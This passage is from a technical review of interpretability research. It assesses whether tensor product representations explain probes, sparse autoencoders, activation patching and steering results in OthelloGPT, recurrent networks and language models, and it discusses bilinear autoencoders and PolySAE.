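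The comparison somewhat favours the bilinear probe, which was trained under its restriction. The control used a decomposition to compress finished probes without retraining them, and it minimised the error in their weights rather than in their predictions. The bilinear probe also extracts more numbers from h, 52 × 2 = 104 compared with 80 for the control. A low-rank probe trained from the start would be a better comparison.

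A bigger problem comes from another control, which assigned each of the 192 square-state pairs a random vector and represented a board as the sum of its 64 pair vectors. A bilinear probe read this atomic pair code with 99% accuracy too, so high accuracy from a compact probe is not evidence that OthelloGPT's directions share parts.

The probe may manage this because it has to choose among only three states, so it can tolerate some crosstalk and does not need to recover a filler exactly. If 64 role vectors of 52 numbers each are spread out as evenly as possible, the crosstalk is typically about √(64/52 − 1) = 0.48 times as long as the right filler. A rough calculation suggests that the probe would still classify about 99% of squares correctly on random boards.

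### Square vectors that resemble a board

The learned square vectors provide better evidence. For each square, Lee and colleagues found the squares with the most similar vectors, and about 60% of these were its actual neighbours on the board. Most of the others lay in the same row, column or diagonal. They then predicted the cosine similarity of every pair of square vectors from how many rows and columns apart the squares are:

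| Data for the probe | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| OthelloGPT's vectors | 0.54 |
| Random pair vectors, boards from real games | 0.24 |
| Boards with random states | 0.03 |

Part of the pattern comes from real games, because the states of nearby squares are related. The difference between 0.54 and 0.24 suggests that some of the rest comes from OthelloGPT's own vectors.

As with any fitted TPR, the angles between the role vectors are not unique, because M can absorb an invertible change to them. The controls are therefore essential, since a difference between probes trained in the same way must come from the data. But the result still doesn't show that OthelloGPT contains a vector for each square. Comparing the linear probes' directions for neighbouring squares would be a useful check, because those directions don't depend on how they are factored.

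To find out whether the board representation affects the model's moves, Lee and colleagues edited it. They changed the state of an occupied square by swapping one outer product for another in B, converted this into a change in h with the pseudoinverse of M, and applied it at every layer. If the model uses this representation, its predictions should become the legal moves for the altered board. The model made almost no errors in 1,000 test positions, even when several squares changed at once.

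However, adding the ordinary linear probe directions worked about as well. The researchers tried edit strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 at each test position, which gave both methods a good chance to succeed. The experiment shows that the model uses the information, but it gives no reason to prefer the bound description.

Lee and colleagues claim only that a TPR can factor the directions that linear probes find in OthelloGPT. They do not claim that the model computes tensor products or keeps separate subspaces for squares and states. They also acknowledge that someone has to know beforehand which structure to look for.

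### Four methods from one fitted TPR

Zhang and McCoy argue more broadly that if one fitted TPR can reproduce the results of several interpretability methods, its structure may explain why all of them work. They tested this on the recurrent networks that copy or reverse six symbols, three language models, and three embedding models.

The 29,645 sentences for the language and embedding models all followed one template, "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. Because the sentences were so uniform and the roles were specified by hand, the results do not show how well the approach would work on varied text.

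#### Analogies and probes

An additive analogy such as 2 1 7 − 3 1 0 + 3 5 0 ≈ 2 5 7 usually requires three vectors from the network. As derived earlier, a fitted TPR predicts the change from 1 to 5 in second position, so the analogy needs only one vector from the network and the calculated difference. This version gave the right sequence or sentence at least as often as the usual one. The test was stricter than many word-analogy tests because it kept the original inputs among the possible answers.

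In ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, replacing one subject with another shifted the vector in a similar direction across sentences. The shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with each other and 0.94 with the TPR's prediction. The second figure is probably higher because the fit averages over many sentences. As before, though, atomic pair codes would produce the same analogies.

The probes calculated from TPRs were usually close to trained ones, with some clear exceptions:

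| Network and target | Trained probe | Probe from the TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, copying, third symbol | 99.78% | 93.22% |
| GRU, reversing, first symbol | 58.70% | 57.34% |
| LSTM, reversing, first symbol | 65.86% | 75.62% |
| LSTM, copying, fifth symbol | 85.14% | 71.68% |
| ModernBERT, subject | 99.26% | 89.61% |
| EmbeddingGemma, subject | 99.83% | 100.00% |

GRUs and LSTMs are recurrent networks with gates that control what information they keep. Both kinds of probe tend to do poorly on the same symbols. But the GRU reverses every test sequence correctly, so its vector must contain the first symbol in a form its own decoder can use.

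Zhang and McCoy count this in favour of TPRs, because the decoder also works almost perfectly with fitted TPR vectors. But those vectors are built from the correct symbols, and the probe derived from the TPR fails on the real vectors, as the trained one does. So the TPR does not explain how the decoder succeeds where the probes fail.

#### Do the directions share fillers?

The calculated probes for subject and object use the same noun vectors, and Zhang and McCoy suggest that the trained probes may also depend on shared filler representations. The fit alone cannot establish this, because each filler vector has at least 128 numbers and there are only 82 words. The filler vectors could therefore all be linearly independent, in which case a good fit is no evidence of sharing.

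In a more informative test in their appendix, they fitted TPRs to the embedding models on sentences in which seven of the nouns never appeared as subjects and seven others never appeared as objects. The fitted vectors explained 95.1% of the variance on sentences with the missing noun-role combinations, compared with 97.3% on sentences with familiar ones. This is only possible if a noun's contribution as a subject is largely predictable from its contribution as an object. The result is good evidence that, at least in embedding models, the directions for different roles have parts in common.

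They ran a similar test on the recurrent networks, hiding one symbol in each position. Decoders given the fitted vectors were right 94.0% of the time on average. The lowest accuracy was 82.3%, for a GRU that copies. These figures are harder to interpret because many test sequences contain only one hidden pair, which a decoder may be able to place by elimination.

#### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE calculated from a TPR has one feature for every word-role pair, such as actor-as-subject. Each feature's encoder weights are the pair's reading direction. Zhang and McCoy compared it with two trained SAEs. One was a top-k SAE, which keeps only the strongest k features, and the other learned from labels that told it which pairs each sentence contained. They also measured feature quality, the chance that a feature is stronger in a sentence with its concept than in one without. These are the ranges over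 the six models:

| SAE | Variance explained | Feature quality |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 97.1–99.0% | 72.5–97.9% |
| Trained with labels | 96.5–99.8% | 97.26–99.99% |
| Calculated from the TPR | 91.6–99.3% | 94.92–99.98% |

The calculated SAE's high feature quality shows that a TPR's reading directions can serve as SAE features. This SAE's advantage over the top-k SAE means little, because the TPR came with the correct words and roles, while the top-k SAE had to learn them.

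The reconstruction scores are weaker evidence for TPRs than they seem. In the three language models, the calculated SAE explained 98–99% of the variance, while the TPRs explained only 64–74%. The SAE can do better because it receives the model's actual vector. Apart from setting negative strengths to zero, its encoder and decoder just project that vector onto the space spanned by 159 directions. Other sets of 159 directions, such as principal components, might reconstruct the vectors equally well, but the comparison does not include them.

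#### Activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher copies a vector from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another and sees how the answer changes. The source prompt here is "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the destination prompt has "actor" in place of "linguist". If copying one vector makes the model answer "linguist" on the destination prompt, that vector carries information about the subject.

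Zhang and McCoy replace one of the two runs with a calculation:

h_dest = h_source − W vec((f_linguist − f_actor)r_subjectᵀ)

The resulting scores had a correlation of at least 0.9998 with those from standard patching in each of three language models, across all layers and 14 token positions.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The equation constructs the destination vector, while standard patching inserts the source vector. The experiment's description does not make clear how the constructed vector enters the run. If the real source vector still overwrites it, the two methods would agree regardless of what the TPR predicted. Such close agreement is also surprising for a method based on imperfect fits.

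Even if the constructed vector does go into the model, most of it is a real activation from the source prompt. Zhang and McCoy report no baseline that would show how much the TPR contributes, such as the source vector with no edit or with the edit for the wrong noun. The edits to GPT-OSS by McCoy and colleagues are a much better test of whether bound parts affect behaviour, because they had to produce a specific new answer.

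### Autoencoders that multiply

In all of these experiments, the researchers had to supply the roles. An SAE needs no such labels, so an SAE with multiplication might be able to discover roles and fillers by itself. There is some reason to try this, because Huang and colleagues could recover much of the binding information in an image model's summary vector only with a probe that multiplies.

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, put the multiplication in the encoder. Each feature is the product of two linear read-outs of the same vector x, (l·x)(r·x). The decoder reconstructs the grid x ⊗ x, which contains the product of every pair of numbers in x, though a shortcut in the calculation avoids writing the grid out. They trained the autoencoder on one layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model.

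Dooms and Gauderis looked for concepts that need more than one direction by grouping features that behaved alike and plotting the model's vectors in the three dimensions that mattered most to each group. They inspected about 50 groups, and roughly half showed some nonlinear structure. In one, the first digits of years formed a circle. They hand-picked the published plots and left causal tests to future work.

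Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. Their simplest features are squared read-outs, (w·x)², and their composite features are weighted sums of several squares. A composite feature can therefore respond to a region such as an ellipsoid. Using composites reduced the reconstruction error in language models. Because of the squaring, the features respond identically to x and −x.

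These autoencoders multiply a vector by itself, whereas a TPR multiplies a filler by a role. A product of read-outs for "red" and "floor" is large when both concepts are strongly present, whether or not the floor is red. In the earlier additive code, a red floor with a blue wall and a blue floor with a red wall both gave (6, 3), so any product of those numbers is also the same for both rooms. If a model's vector contains the pairing, products may help detect it, but the method doesn't separate a feature into a filler and a role. The researchers instead found shapes, such as the circle of years.

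#### PolySAE

Koromilas and colleagues change only the decoder of the SAE. Their PolySAE still sums the directions of the active features, but it also adds a direction for each pair of them, multiplied by both their strengths, and for each triple, multiplied by all three. Their standard example is "Starbucks", which means more than "star" plus "coffee". An ordinary SAE needs a separate feature for the company, but PolySAE can add a direction that appears only when "star" and "coffee" are active together.

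With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, too many to learn separately. PolySAE instead gives every feature i a short vector uᵢ and calculates the direction for a pair as

d_ij = C(uᵢ * uⱼ)

where * multiplies corresponding numbers and C is a matrix shared by all pairs. For GPT-2 Small this adds only about 3% to the number of parameters.

The researchers compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models of up to two billion parameters, using three ways of enforcing sparsity. They measured how well the single best feature classified texts, for example by language or topic. PolySAE's average F1 score was about 8 points higher, with similar reconstruction error. The gain ranged from 10.8 points for the top-k version on GPT-2 Small to 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B.

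They also tested whether the pair terms reflect composition or merely which features often occur together. The strength of a pair term correlated at only 0.06 with how often its two features were active together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE features. This rules out the possibility that pair terms simply count co-occurrences, but random pair strengths would also have a correlation near zero. As a more direct test, they asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how well pairs matched the concept that their two features implied. It scored 8,550 of 70,000 pairs (12%) above 0.9, a figure that would be more informative alongside the rate for randomly matched features.

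In a steering experiment, the researchers added the directions for "canada" and "oil" to GPT-2's vectors while it completed a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline. With PolySAE's directions, the model named Keystone XL, and with an ordinary SAE's, it named the Trans Mountain pipeline. PolySAE did better than the ordinary SAE for 21 of 27 such concepts. The edit was the sum of the two features' ordinary directions and left out the pair term, so the experiment shows that PolySAE learned useful single-feature directions but does not test the effect of its pair directions.

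Koromilas and colleagues cite Smolensky's tensor products as an inspiration, but PolySAE does not assign roles. Its direction for features i and j is the same as for j and i. Suppose "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both activate the features for cats, dogs, subject and object, all with equal strength. The decoder then adds the same six pair terms for both sentences, so its output is the same. Separate encoder features for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object could distinguish the sentences, but each would again be an atomic pair of word and role.

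Wattenberg and Viégas proposed a different way to look for shared parts, by searching for a single linear transformation that matches up many redundant features in an existing SAE. For example, one could take the features for nouns as subjects and for the same nouns as objects, use half of the nouns to fit a matrix that turns subject features into object features, and test it on the other half. If it worked, the SAE's feature directions would have a common structure that the SAE was not designed to find, although a person would still have to recognise which features belonged to which role.
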